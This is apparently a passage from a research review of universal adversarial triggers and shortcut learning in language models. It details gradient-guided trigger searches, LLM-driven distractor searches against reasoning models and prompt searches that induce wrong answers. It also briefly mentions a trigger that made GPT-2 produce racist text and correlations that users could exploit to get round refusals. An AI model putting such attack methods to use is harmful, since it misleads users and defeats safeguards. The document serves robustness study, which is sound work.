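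Once someone has found such a phrase, other people can use it without any access to the model.

### How the search finds a trigger

Write t for the trigger, x for an input, and ỹ for the label that the attacker wants the model to predict. The loss L is small when the model gives ỹ a high probability. The search looks for the trigger that minimises

average over all x of L(ỹ, f(t; x)),

where f(t; x) is the model's output when t comes before x. A search on a single input would minimise the same loss for one x. Here, a new word in the trigger is worth keeping only if it lowers the average.

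To attack the review classifier, Wallace and colleagues start with the phrase "the the the", attach it to a batch of positive reviews, and improve it one word at a time. They rank replacement words by HotFlip's first-order estimate, (e′ − e) · ∇L, with the gradient averaged over the batch.

As an invented example, suppose "the" has the embedding (1, 1). The gradient at the first position is (−0.4, 0.2) for one review and (−0.2, 0) for another, so the average is (−0.3, 0.1). Three candidate words would then have these estimates:

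- Word A, with embedding (3, 0), changes the loss by about 2 × (−0.3) + (−1) × 0.1 = −0.7.
- Word B, with embedding (2, 2), changes it by about 1 × (−0.3) + 1 × 0.1 = −0.2.
- Word C, with embedding (0, 1), changes it by about (−1) × (−0.3) + 0 × 0.1 = 0.3.

The search shortlists A and B and runs the model on the whole batch with each. If the measured loss falls by 0.1 with A and 0.4 with B, the search keeps B, although A had the better estimate. It then moves to the second position, and goes through the trigger repeatedly with new batches until the words stop changing.

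The real shortlists had 20 words per position for reviews and 40 for SNLI. Testing more candidates made the triggers much more effective. On SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues also used a beam of five, so each position after the first required testing up to 5 × 20 = 100 sequences. The beam helped considerably on SQuAD but only slightly with the classifiers. Searches from different random starting points ended with similar losses, which suggests that a model has many effective triggers.

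An error that recurs on many inputs reveals more about a model than an error on one. A search tailored to one input can try thousands of phrases, so it may find one that causes an error on that input but on almost no others. If a phrase causes errors on most inputs that the search never used, it must exploit something the model does regardless of the rest of the text. Researchers can also study one phrase in more detail than they could study thousands.

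### Triggers for reviews and sentence pairs

Wallace and colleagues barred the search from using words that express a sentiment, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review could reasonably change its classification. Even so, adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further. On positive reviews, accuracy was 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

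On SNLI, a single word in front of the hypothesis was enough. The search used two models, ESIM and a decomposable attention model (DA). A third, which combined DA with a different kind of embedding called ELMo, played no part in the search. The table shows each model's accuracy with some of the words:

| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | (no trigger) | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
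| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | (no trigger) | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.06% | 15.84% | 28.86% |
| Contradiction | (no trigger) | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |

The third model did about as badly as the other two on entailment, so these triggers don't depend on one network's parameters. Most of the words occur unusually often with one label in SNLI, which would affect any model trained on it.

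Accuracy on contradictions was much harder to lower. The five most effective words reduced it by an average of only 8 to 19 points, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats many of the premise's words, and a fixed word can't increase that overlap. This would explain why triggers rarely produced an entailment label, but not why so few contradictions became neutral.

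The meaning of the labels may explain some of the difference. If the premise is "A boy holds a toy" and the hypothesis changes from "a boy has a toy" to "sad a boy has a toy", a person might take this to mean that the boy is sad. The premise leaves that open, so "neutral" would be a sensible label. Adding "nobody" could reverse the hypothesis's meaning. But adding a detail to a hypothesis that contradicts the premise usually leaves the contradiction in place. A careful reader might therefore also change many entailment labels and few contradiction labels.

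Wallace and colleagues report no human labels for the altered pairs, so it is unclear how many of the models' new predictions were wrong. The review triggers are better evidence of a fault, because the phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" gives no reason to think a reviewer disliked a film.

### Forcing a chosen answer

For SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues chose a wrong answer for each type of question, then searched for words to put around it to form a trigger. For "where" questions, one trigger was "; into where : new york where people where where". They placed the trigger in front of the passage and counted a success only if the model answered exactly "new york".

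AddAny could copy words from each question into its distractor. A universal trigger has to work on questions the search has not seen, so it can reliably match only the type of question.

The target was a version of BiDAF. Three other models served only to test transfer: QANet, a BiDAF model with ELMo embeddings, and one that also reads words character by character. As a control, the researchers inserted the chosen answer without the surrounding words:

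| Question type | Chosen answer | BiDAF, answer alone | BiDAF, full trigger | Other models, answer alone | Other models, full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why (155 questions) | A violent phrase | 0.6% | 31.6% | 0.0–12.9% | 14.2–49.7% |
| Who (1,109) | "donald trump" | 13.8% | 48.3% | 1.0–14.5% | 4.2–21.9% |
| When (713) | "january 2014" | 28.6% | 44.0% | 7.7–26.5% | 18.0–31.4% |
| Where (478) | "new york" | 16.9% | 46.7% | 0.2–5.4% | 5.9–9.4% |

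The surrounding words matter for BiDAF, especially on "why" questions. The control also shows that some of the apparent transfer has little to do with the search. QANet gave the chosen date for 20.8% of "when" questions with the full trigger, and for 19.2% with only "january 2014" added to the start of the passage.

Searching against two BiDAF models at once, trained from different random starting points, usually improved transfer. On the ELMo model, success on "where" questions rose from 5.9% to 30.7%, but the new "when" trigger succeeded on only 24.8% of questions, less than the date alone. On BiDAF itself, the "who" trigger's success rate fell from 48.3% to 34.4%, as we would expect if the first search had partly exploited the quirks of one network.

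The same method also found a short prompt that made GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, produce racist and offensive text.

### Taking the triggers apart

Since each trigger is a single phrase, Wallace and colleagues could change its parts and measure the effect. They first replaced only the chosen answer in each trigger. With "los angeles" instead of "new york", the "where" trigger succeeded on 49.2% of questions, slightly more than before. With new answers, the triggers for the other question types succeeded on 40.8% to 45.3%. The surrounding words therefore make BiDAF likely to select whatever suitable phrase they enclose.

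They then shuffled the surrounding words ten times and, separately, moved each trigger to the end of the passage. These tests used the triggers from the search against two models:

| Question type | Original trigger | Average after shuffling | Best of ten shuffles | At the end of the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6% | 1.7% | 6.5% | 37.4% |
| Who | 34.4% | 27.8% | 30.7% | 13.5% |
| When | 39.4% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 13.9% |
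| Where | 42.9% | 34.8% | 40.8% | 31.6% |

The "who" and "where" triggers remained almost as effective when their words were shuffled, so BiDAF seems to respond mainly to words like "who" and "where" being near a name. Word order was crucial for the "why" trigger, in which "because" and a colon come directly before the answer. Shuffling usually separates them from it. Wallace and colleagues conclude that each trigger has several effective orders, but even the best shuffle of the "why" trigger kept only about a fifth of its original success.

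The search had optimised every trigger for the front of the passage. When placed at the end instead, the "who" and "when" triggers succeeded less than half as often, while the "why" trigger did slightly better.

Finally, the researchers removed words from the triggers one at a time. This always made the triggers less effective on BiDAF but sometimes made them more effective on the ELMo model, apparently because the removed words had helped only with BiDAF. On the ELMo model, a shorter "why" trigger raised the success rate from 49.7% to 72.9%, and "where new york where where where" succeeded on 51.3% of "where" questions.

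However, Wallace and colleagues chose which words to remove by running the ELMo model, so this is not transfer in the strict sense. With only 155 "why" questions, the best of many shortened versions may also do somewhat better on those questions than it would on new ones. The paper's often-quoted claim about "why" questions comes from the 72.9% figure, so it describes a trigger adjusted to the ELMo model, not the original attack on BiDAF.

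The repeated question words fit other evidence that these models select a phrase of the right type and make little use of the rest of the question.

### Fact checking and words that change the right answer

The doubt about "nobody" on SNLI proved serious in fact checking. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) attacked a RoBERTa model that predicts whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They put one word in front of each claim and measured F1, which here scores the predicted labels rather than word overlap.

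The ten best words for changing predictions from "supported" to "refuted" lowered the average F1 from 0.938 to 0.060. The most effective were "only", "nothing" and "nobody". Across all pairs of labels, 8 of the 18 strongest triggers were negation words. The new predictions may often have been correct, because adding such words can change what a claim means. For example, evidence that calls Cyprus a major tourist destination does not support the claim that *only* Cyprus is one.

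Atanasova and colleagues therefore added a second objective to the search. Another model rates how similar a claim is in meaning with and without the trigger, and the search tries to keep this rating high. In simplified form, each candidate word now gets the score

0.6 × estimated change in the fact checker's loss + 0.4 × estimated change in the similarity loss,

and the search prefers the lowest. They gave similarity the smaller weight because equal weights tended to leave the starting word in place.

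With this objective, the average F1 on supported claims was 0.702 instead of 0.060. Across all labels, the average F1 was 0.866 without triggers, 0.602 with triggers from the first search and 0.763 with triggers from the second. Much of the original drop therefore came from words that tend to change a claim's meaning.

The second search still produced "never", which lowered F1 on supported claims to 0.048. The similarity model rated "never" slightly worse than "nothing", so its score did reflect the change in meaning. But adding two objectives lets a large gain on one outweigh a loss on the other. A fixed minimum for similarity would have prevented this.

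Atanasova and colleagues also used GPT-2 to write new claims that contained trigger words and read like normal sentences, such as "The KGB was only controlled by a military service." People then labeled the claims. The fact checker scored 0.534 on claims with triggers from the first search and 0.635 on those from the second. It is hard to tell how much the triggers affected these scores, because they don't report a score for GPT-2's claims without triggers. The annotators also often disagreed about the correct label, and a third person then settled it.

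### Irrelevant sentences for reasoning models

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would disrupt any mathematics problem, unlike the distractors in GSM-IC and NoOp, which their creators fitted to particular problems. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to run, so the search used a cheaper model from the same family, DeepSeek V3, in place of DeepSeek-R1:

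1. Give GPT-4o a problem that V3 can solve, and ask it to add misleading text before or after the problem without changing its meaning.
2. Run V3 on the new version, and have another language model compare its answer with the correct one.
3. If V3 is still right, show GPT-4o the failed attempt and ask for another, up to 20 times.
4. Try the successful versions on R1.
5. Check the remaining problems by hand, and pick out added sentences that could go with any problem.

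The search misled V3 on 574 of 1,618 problems, and R1 also appeared to get 114 of these altered problems wrong. Only about 60% of the 114 kept their original meaning, and R1 was actually wrong on about 80% of those. That leaves roughly 55 valid failures.

Rajeev and colleagues selected three sentences: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives", and "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" Their search worked on one problem at a time, whereas the search by Wallace and colleagues averaged a loss over many inputs. Rajeev and colleagues tested the sentences on other problems only after the search.

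For this test they used 225 problems, R1, and a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's output. The figures show how many times the normal error rate each model reached:

| Model | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Smaller Qwen model | 1.94 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.83 |

The main result, a tripling of errors, comes from the last column, which counts a failure if any of the three sentences leads to a wrong answer. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. But like AddSent's worst-of-five scores, this count includes chance mistakes. If 1.5% is the error rate of a single run, three independent runs without any trigger would include at least one error 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³). The same calculation for the smaller model gives about 8.2%, compared with the reported 8.0%.

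Real errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so three ordinary runs would probably produce fewer failures than this. The sentences may therefore have had some effect, but the combined figure can't show how much.

The separate figures are a fairer test, and they are much smaller. If the columns follow the order in which the paper lists the sentences, the fact about cats had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's errors by 24%. That would contradict the paper's claim that this sentence more than doubles the chance of an error. The counts are also small, since 1.5% of 225 problems is three or four.

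The question about 175 had the largest effect on R1, but it isn't really irrelevant, because a person who was stuck might take it as a hint. In one geometry problem, R1 answered 61 without the added question. With it, R1 ran into contradictions and settled on 175, explaining that the problem suggested an answer near that number. Its response also grew from 2,346 tokens to 16,420.

Longer responses were more common than wrong ones. With a trigger, 28.0% of R1's responses, 26.4% of OpenAI o1's and 42.2% of the smaller Qwen model's were more than 1.5 times as long as the response to the original problem. However, a model's responses to the same problem also vary in length, and Rajeev and colleagues give no figures for repeated runs without a trigger.

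Rajeev and colleagues also don't compare their three sentences with arbitrary irrelevant ones. Ordinary distractors lowered accuracy on GSM-IC without any search, so we can't tell whether the searched sentences lower accuracy more than arbitrary ones would. All of these figures come from the first version of the paper, from March 2025, which they revised that July.

### Irrelevant system prompts

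A system prompt is an instruction that a language model receives before the user's question, so the same text can accompany every input. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for system prompts that are unrelated to the task but still change the model's answers. They mainly wanted to raise accuracy rather than cause errors.

A language model, Qwen 3.5 27B, wrote 24 candidate prompts based on, for example, a persona, a ritual or a style of formatting. A filter rejected any that contained words related to the task, such as "equation", "calculate" and "number" for mathematics. The program then measured the target model's accuracy with each prompt, kept the best five and asked for 24 variations on them. After three such rounds, it used one set of questions to choose the final prompt and another to test it. Like the search by Wallace and colleagues, this one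 scores a phrase by its average effect over many inputs, but it needs only the model's answers.

The table shows average accuracy over seven sets of questions, including mathematics, medicine and murder mysteries. The general prompts are standard instructions, such as to reason step by step. PromptWizard is a program that writes a prompt for a specific task.

| Model | Best of seven general prompts | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt for each set | One irrelevant prompt for all sets |
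|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 43.84% | 39.61% | 42.74% | 41.08% |
| A Llama model from Meta | 37.91% | 34.12% | 37.70% | 34.26% |
| A model from the Allen Institute for AI | 49.40% | 58.13% | 57.77% | 53.61% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 60.07% | 67.99% | 73.24% | 73.26% |

Only the largest model clearly did best with the irrelevant prompts, and for that model a single prompt worked as well as seven separate ones. The other three models did slightly better with a relevant prompt.

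The largest model's results may reflect how it presented its answers more than its ability to solve the problems. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it scored between 47% and 83% with the general prompts and 92% with an irrelevant one. GPT-4o had reached about 95% on similar problems in 2024, so the lower scores are suspicious. The model may have lost marks because its replies were too long or in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. The irrelevant prompts had to tell the model to answer the user's question directly, and some also dealt with formatting, so they could have fixed such a problem without improving the model's reasoning.

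Batorski and colleagues found that the prompts were no closer in meaning to the tasks than random unrelated text was. The prompts were also often much shorter than PromptWizard's, so length doesn't explain their success. But the main comparison doesn't include an irrelevant prompt picked without a search, which would show how much the search contributed. The researchers also conclude from transfer tests that the prompts depend on the particular model and set of questions. Unlike these prompts, "nobody" worked just as well on a model that the search had never used.

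The same search found prompts that made models choose the first option, give wrong answers, or answer arithmetic problems with an even or prime number. These prompts usually worked better than a direct command such as "Always pick the first answer". However, they are less clearly irrelevant, because Batorski and colleagues used prompts about being first to get models to pick the first option, and asked for themes of misdirection to get wrong answers. A model that followed such a prompt may have been responding to its meaning.

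## Tracing the failures to shortcuts in the training data

Adding "nobody" to a hypothesis made three different SNLI models fail on nearly every entailment example, although the search had used only two of them. All three may have failed because they learned the same shortcut from the same training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more difficult conditions.

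They illustrate this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures made the same way. When the researchers changed the locations, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned location. The researchers had intended it to learn shape, but shape worked no better than the other two rules on the training pictures.

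A successful adversarial search doesn't identify the rule behind a failure. The search may have exploited a peculiarity of one network's parameters, or produced an input too strange to have a right answer. Geirhos and colleagues say only that a successful attack suggests that "something akin to shortcut learning may be occurring". To trace a failure to a shortcut, researchers need to:

- name the cue that the model is supposed to use
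- show that the cue is correlated with the correct answer in the training data
- alter the cue alone and show that the predictions change as expected.

*UNMASK* (2026) automates a similar procedure for text classifiers. A language model proposes patterns in the training texts and writes a true-or-false test for each, so a program can check exactly which texts contain it. Another language model later edits texts to test how the classifier responds.

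### Guessing the label without the premise

An SNLI hypothesis shouldn't reveal its label, because the label depends on the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it reached 52% to 54%, compared with about 35%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) got 69.0% on SNLI with a neural network that also saw only the hypotheses, and did better than always choosing the most common label on six of the ten datasets they tried.

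Gururangan and colleagues trace these cues to the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses. A worker can easily contradict a picture of people doing something by writing that they are sleeping, or that nobody is there. A worker can write a neutral hypothesis by adding a reason or a detail, such as that someone is sad, and an entailed one by replacing "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this replacement, since their example of entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" became typical entailment words. Length is also a cue, since half of all neutral hypotheses have at least nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

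Some hypotheses can be judged from general knowledge, so success without the premise isn't always due to a dataset artefact. For example, one of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested includes hypotheses about whether experts, or a campaign, were "sentient". But general knowledge isn't enough to judge whether "a man is sleeping" contradicts an unseen premise.

The hypothesis-only results show that the cues exist, but not whether ordinary models use them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had been right. ESIM, one of the models in the trigger experiments, scored 92.6% on the examples the classifier got right and 71.3% on the rest. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artefacts. However, a model that used only the same cues would have got nearly all of the second group wrong, so ESIM must also have used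 the premise. The first group may also be easier for legitimate reasons. For example, the word "animal" in a hypothesis is a cue for entailment, but it is also correct to infer "animal" from "dog".

Researchers still use this kind of check. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains its hypothesis-only model with ELECTRA.

### Words associated with a label

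In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, and 88% of these were contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues measured such associations with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

The top of the fraction is how often the word and the label occur together, and the bottom is how often they would occur together if they were independent. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 hypotheses for each of the three labels, and "nobody" occurs in 30 of the 3,000 hypotheses, 27 of which are contradictions. The top is 27/3,000 = 0.009 and the bottom is 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 0.0033. The ratio is 2.7, so the PMI is about 0.99 using natural logarithms, where zero would mean no association.

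A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, would score even higher, at log 3 ≈ 1.10. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the counts. If every word in the example gets 100 extra occurrences with each label, the score for "nobody" falls to 0.14 and the rare word's to 0.007.

Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI by this measure, then looked up the trigger words their search had found. All ten triggers for predicting contradiction were above the 97th percentile for that label, and "nobody" ranked highest of all. Eight of the ten triggers for "neutral" were above the 98th percentile for that label. The triggers for "entailment" were less consistent. Five were below the 85th percentile, including "conspicuous" at the 22nd, and these triggers rarely worked anyway.

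They then skipped the search and added words with a high PMI for contradiction. The decomposable attention model had labelled 89.46% of the entailment examples correctly, but its accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no" in front of the hypothesis. A person might think that "no", like "nobody", reverses the meaning. But adding "tv" reduced accuracy further, to 1.45%, and it is hard to see how that word could make a true statement false.

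The new predictions also matched the words' associations with labels. "Nobody" made the model label 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. "Championship" made it label 98.40% of them as neutral, and words such as "win" and "competition" are typical of neutral hypotheses. The evidence for a shortcut is strong for these words because researchers have identified the cue, measured its correlation with the label and changed only that cue. But Gururangan and colleagues point out that even the most distinctive words are not very frequent, so no single word explains much of a model's ordinary accuracy.

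### Word overlap between the two sentences

Another possible cue is how many of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Since the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of the hypotheses that use only words from the premise are entailed.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS for models trained on MNLI. It covers three rules that a model might have learned, each of which says that the premise entails a certain kind of hypothesis:

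| Hypotheses that the rule treats as entailed | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Any made from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Any unbroken sequence of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

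MNLI's training set has 2,158 examples that support the shared-words rule, the broadest of these rules, and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a separate rule about negation to get these right and still rely on shared words elsewhere.

BERT labelled 84% of the MNLI test set correctly. On HANS, it was right at least 95% of the time when the hypothesis followed. When it didn't, BERT's accuracy was 16%, 4% and 16% for the three rules, although guessing would give 50%. None of the three older models exceeded 11% on these examples. Crowdworkers found HANS difficult too, but they scored 75% when the hypothesis followed and 77% when it didn't, so these rules probably didn't cause their errors.

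HANS keeps the overlap high while the correct label changes. The results show that the models missed differences in meaning, but not that overlap determined their predictions. McCoy and colleagues mention a complementary test by Naik and colleagues, who added "and true is true" to the end of existing hypotheses. This lowers the overlap without changing the label, and the results also suggested that models rely on overlap.

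BERT did not apply the rule everywhere. It scored 39% when the premise joined two people with "and", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT could not make this distinction, because the same version had done well on grammar tests that require it. After they added 30,000 examples built from the same sentence patterns as HANS to the training data, BERT scored close to 100% on every part of the test. It may partly have memorised the patterns, but it could clearly represent the difference, which it had seldom needed for the examples in MNLI.

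### Mixed evidence on SQuAD

SQuAD doesn't have an equally simple shortcut. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested QANet on versions of SQuAD that removed the useful information from the question or from the passage. The model scored 79.1 F1 on the real data, 14.8 with randomly assigned questions, and 4.0 with possible answers scattered among random words instead of a passage. Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed". Other datasets were much easier to solve without a useful question or passage. On one of the artificial bAbI tasks, a model reached 91% accuracy without the passage and 93% with it.

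A model can find the answer from only part of a question. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, gave BiDAF only the beginning of each SQuAD question. Its F1 was 77.2 with full questions, 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one. In a passage about the hacking of Sony Pictures, the word "When" was enough to find the answer because the passage contained only one date.

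Wallace and colleagues cite this study as showing that predictions often stay the same when only the question word remains. The scores suggest this happens on a minority of SQuAD questions, since F1 would otherwise have stayed much closer to 77.2. The scores are still consistent with the results of input reduction, because Sugawara and colleagues always kept the first words instead of searching for the best ones.

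There is better evidence that models take their answers from the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Sugawara and colleagues found that this sentence contained the answer to 76.3% of SQuAD's development questions. BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest. On AddSent passages the gap was wider, with scores of 58.2 and 35.5. Where the most similar sentence contained the answer, removing the rest of the AddSent passage raised F1 from 58.2 to 81.1.

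AddAny and AddCommon differ almost only in that AddAny could use the question's words, and AddAny lowered scores much further. Word matching is therefore a plausible shortcut on SQuAD, but it was not the only rule BiDAF used, because BiDAF often found answers in sentences less similar to the question.

The evidence is weaker for the words around an answer. Wallace and colleagues adapted PMI to measure which words tend to occur within four words of the answer to each type of question. "Because" ranked highest before the answers to "why" questions, and it also appears in the "why" trigger. But "bani" and "evergreen", which the search put after the date in one "when" trigger, never occurred near the answer to a "when" question in the data.

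They then built 20 phrases for each question type by choosing randomly from the ten highest-ranked words, and reported the best. The table shows how often BiDAF gave the attacker's chosen answer:

| Question type | Chosen answer alone | Best high-PMI phrase | Trigger from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |

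Wallace and colleagues conclude that simple word associations can't fully explain the triggers. That is fair, but their test ignores word order. In the high-PMI phrase for "why", five words separate "because" from the answer. Shuffling the words of the original "why" trigger stopped it from working, so a phrase with "because" in the right place might have done better.

The associations also look more important on other models. On the BiDAF model with ELMo embeddings, the high-PMI phrase for "where" succeeded on 21.5% of questions, compared with 5.9% for the trigger that the search found using a single model. On the model that reads words character by character, the figures for "who" were 32.5% and 15.4%. We would expect this if the associations come from the shared training data while the search partly relies on one network's peculiarities. The comparison somewhat favours the high-PMI phrases,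 though, because Wallace and colleagues chose them by their average success on all the models.

Finally, they cut every question to its question word and added the triggers to the passages. BiDAF gave the false answer they had chosen to 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96.0% of "why" questions. They take this as evidence that the models are heavily biased towards answers of the right type. But if the whole question is "Who?", any person in the passage is a reasonable answer. The same kind of trigger succeeded on fewer than half of the full questions, so the rest of the question often kept BiDAF from choosing the false answer.

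A test like HANS would separate these possibilities better. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) identifies the lack of public test sets of this kind as one of the main gaps in reading comprehension research.

### Why training favours simple cues

Once a model relies on a cue that is usually right, training does little to make it learn anything else. With softmax and the usual loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model gives the correct label, each training example raises that label's score in proportion to 1 − P. If P is 0.4, the increase is proportional to 0.6. Once a cue such as "nobody" has raised P to 0.95, the increase is proportional to only 0.05, even if the model has learned nothing about the premise.

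Examples where the cue is misleading still push the model strongly to learn something other than the cue, but there may be very few of them. The 261 MNLI examples that contradict the overlap rule make up less than 0.1% of the 392,702 in the training set. A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help, because collecting more examples in the same way usually reproduces the same correlations. Geirhos and colleagues add that the standard training algorithm tends to find simple functions first.

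Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, built two artificial reading comprehension datasets in which they knew which questions a shortcut could solve. Models tended to learn those questions before the more challenging ones. When the training data contained a high proportion of shortcut-solvable questions, the models had more trouble learning sophisticated reasoning later.

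### Comparing the explanations

If dataset artefacts cause a failure, the errors should favour the answer associated with the cue, and different models trained on the same data should share them. The SNLI triggers fit both predictions. The explanation works less well for the single-word question "did", which a SQuAD model confidently answered with "Colorado Springs experiments", because no one has identified a pattern in SQuAD that links the two.

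Feng and colleagues' explanation, that training never teaches models to have low confidence on meaningless inputs, fits this case better. It predicts high confidence on fragments even if the dataset has no artefacts. It also predicts that training on fragments should lower this confidence, as Hase and colleagues found on SNLI. But it doesn't predict which answer a model will give, so it can't explain why "nobody" leads models to predict contradiction and "championship" leads them to predict neutral. It also explains AddSent poorly, because the passage and question there make sense and have a correct answer.

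Another possibility is that models use predictive features that people don't notice. Geirhos and colleagues describe such patterns in images and suggest that the tiny changes in many adversarial images work by altering these patterns. If this is right, a new model trained on those features alone should do well on new examples. The CIFAR-10 experiment with 5% of the pixels fits this prediction, although the positions of the pixels may have revealed the labels. Researchers could run a similar test on SQuAD by training a new model on shortened questions and measuring its accuracy on other shortened questions.

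This explanation overlaps with the one about artefacts. Hypothesis length, for example, is both a by-product of how crowdworkers wrote SNLI and a cue that few readers would notice. The difference matters in practice because an artefact should stop being predictive when someone collects the data differently, while some unfamiliar features may remain predictive.

None of these explanations accounts for everything the searches found. AddAny's word sequences were much less effective on models they were not designed for, so the parameters of one network probably explain much of their effect. The same may be true of "bani" and "evergreen".

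### Shortcuts in large language models

A large language model's failures are harder to trace to its training data because outsiders often can't inspect the data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on correlations between a text's grammatical structure and its subject area, and that users can exploit this to get around refusals. But the paper describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative. It could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2, the dataset expected to contain the correlation. It also didn't test reasoning models.

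Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue themselves. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered restaurant reviews so that all the positive ones mentioned the ambiance and none of the negative ones did, and set aside 4,279 reviews that broke this pattern. The model learned to predict a positive label whenever a review mentioned the ambiance. The researchers could use the reviews they had set aside to detect this shortcut.

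*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a similar experiment on factual errors, in which the researchers varied the strength of the misleading correlations. The models made the resulting errors confidently and consistently, so methods that look for low confidence or disagreement between repeated answers missed them. The errors also persisted in larger models. Such experiments show that language models can learn shortcuts, but not which shortcuts a commercial model has learned.

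Other studies test existing models for suspected cues. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) cites earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that language models relied on all three rules in HANS and on negation, position and style. Without the training data, such tests can show that a model responds to a cue but not where it learned to.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) studied models that answer questions about pictures. It identified 124 misleading correlations and found that even the best of 15 models often relied on them. Further training on artificial examples helped the models handle correlations they had not yet encountered but lowered their overall performance. The paper suggests that the models may fundamentally depend on such correlations. That would also explain why removing them lowers performance, since a cue that fails on unusual pictures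 can still be useful on ordinary ones.

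## Training models against the failures found

To stop a model from relying on a shortcut, researchers can train it on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A successful search produces many such examples, so several researchers who designed these searches also used the results for training. But the new examples may contain a shortcut of their own, so a model's score on the attack may rise because it has learned to recognise the attack, not because it reads more carefully.

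### Retraining on added sentences

Jia and Liang ran into this problem when they retrained BiDAF on AddSent passages. Running the full method on the whole training set would have cost too much, so they left out the crowdworkers and used the raw sentence the program produced for each question. They trained the model from scratch on both these examples and the originals. Its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary passages hardly changed (75.8 to 75.1).

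Jia and Liang then moved the distractor from the end of the passage to the beginning and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". A model trained only on ordinary data had an F1 of 34.3 on this version of the attack, about the same as on the original. The retrained model scored just 39.2. They conclude that it had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

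Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both cues. Their method, AddSentDiverse, puts the distractor at a random place in the passage and takes each fake answer from the real SQuAD answers of the same type. A name that is wrong in one training example can then be right in another. They trained a stronger relative of BiDAF, with altered passages making up 20% of the training data, and measured its F1 on several versions of the attack:

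| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Distractor at the end | At the start | At a random place | At the start, with new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
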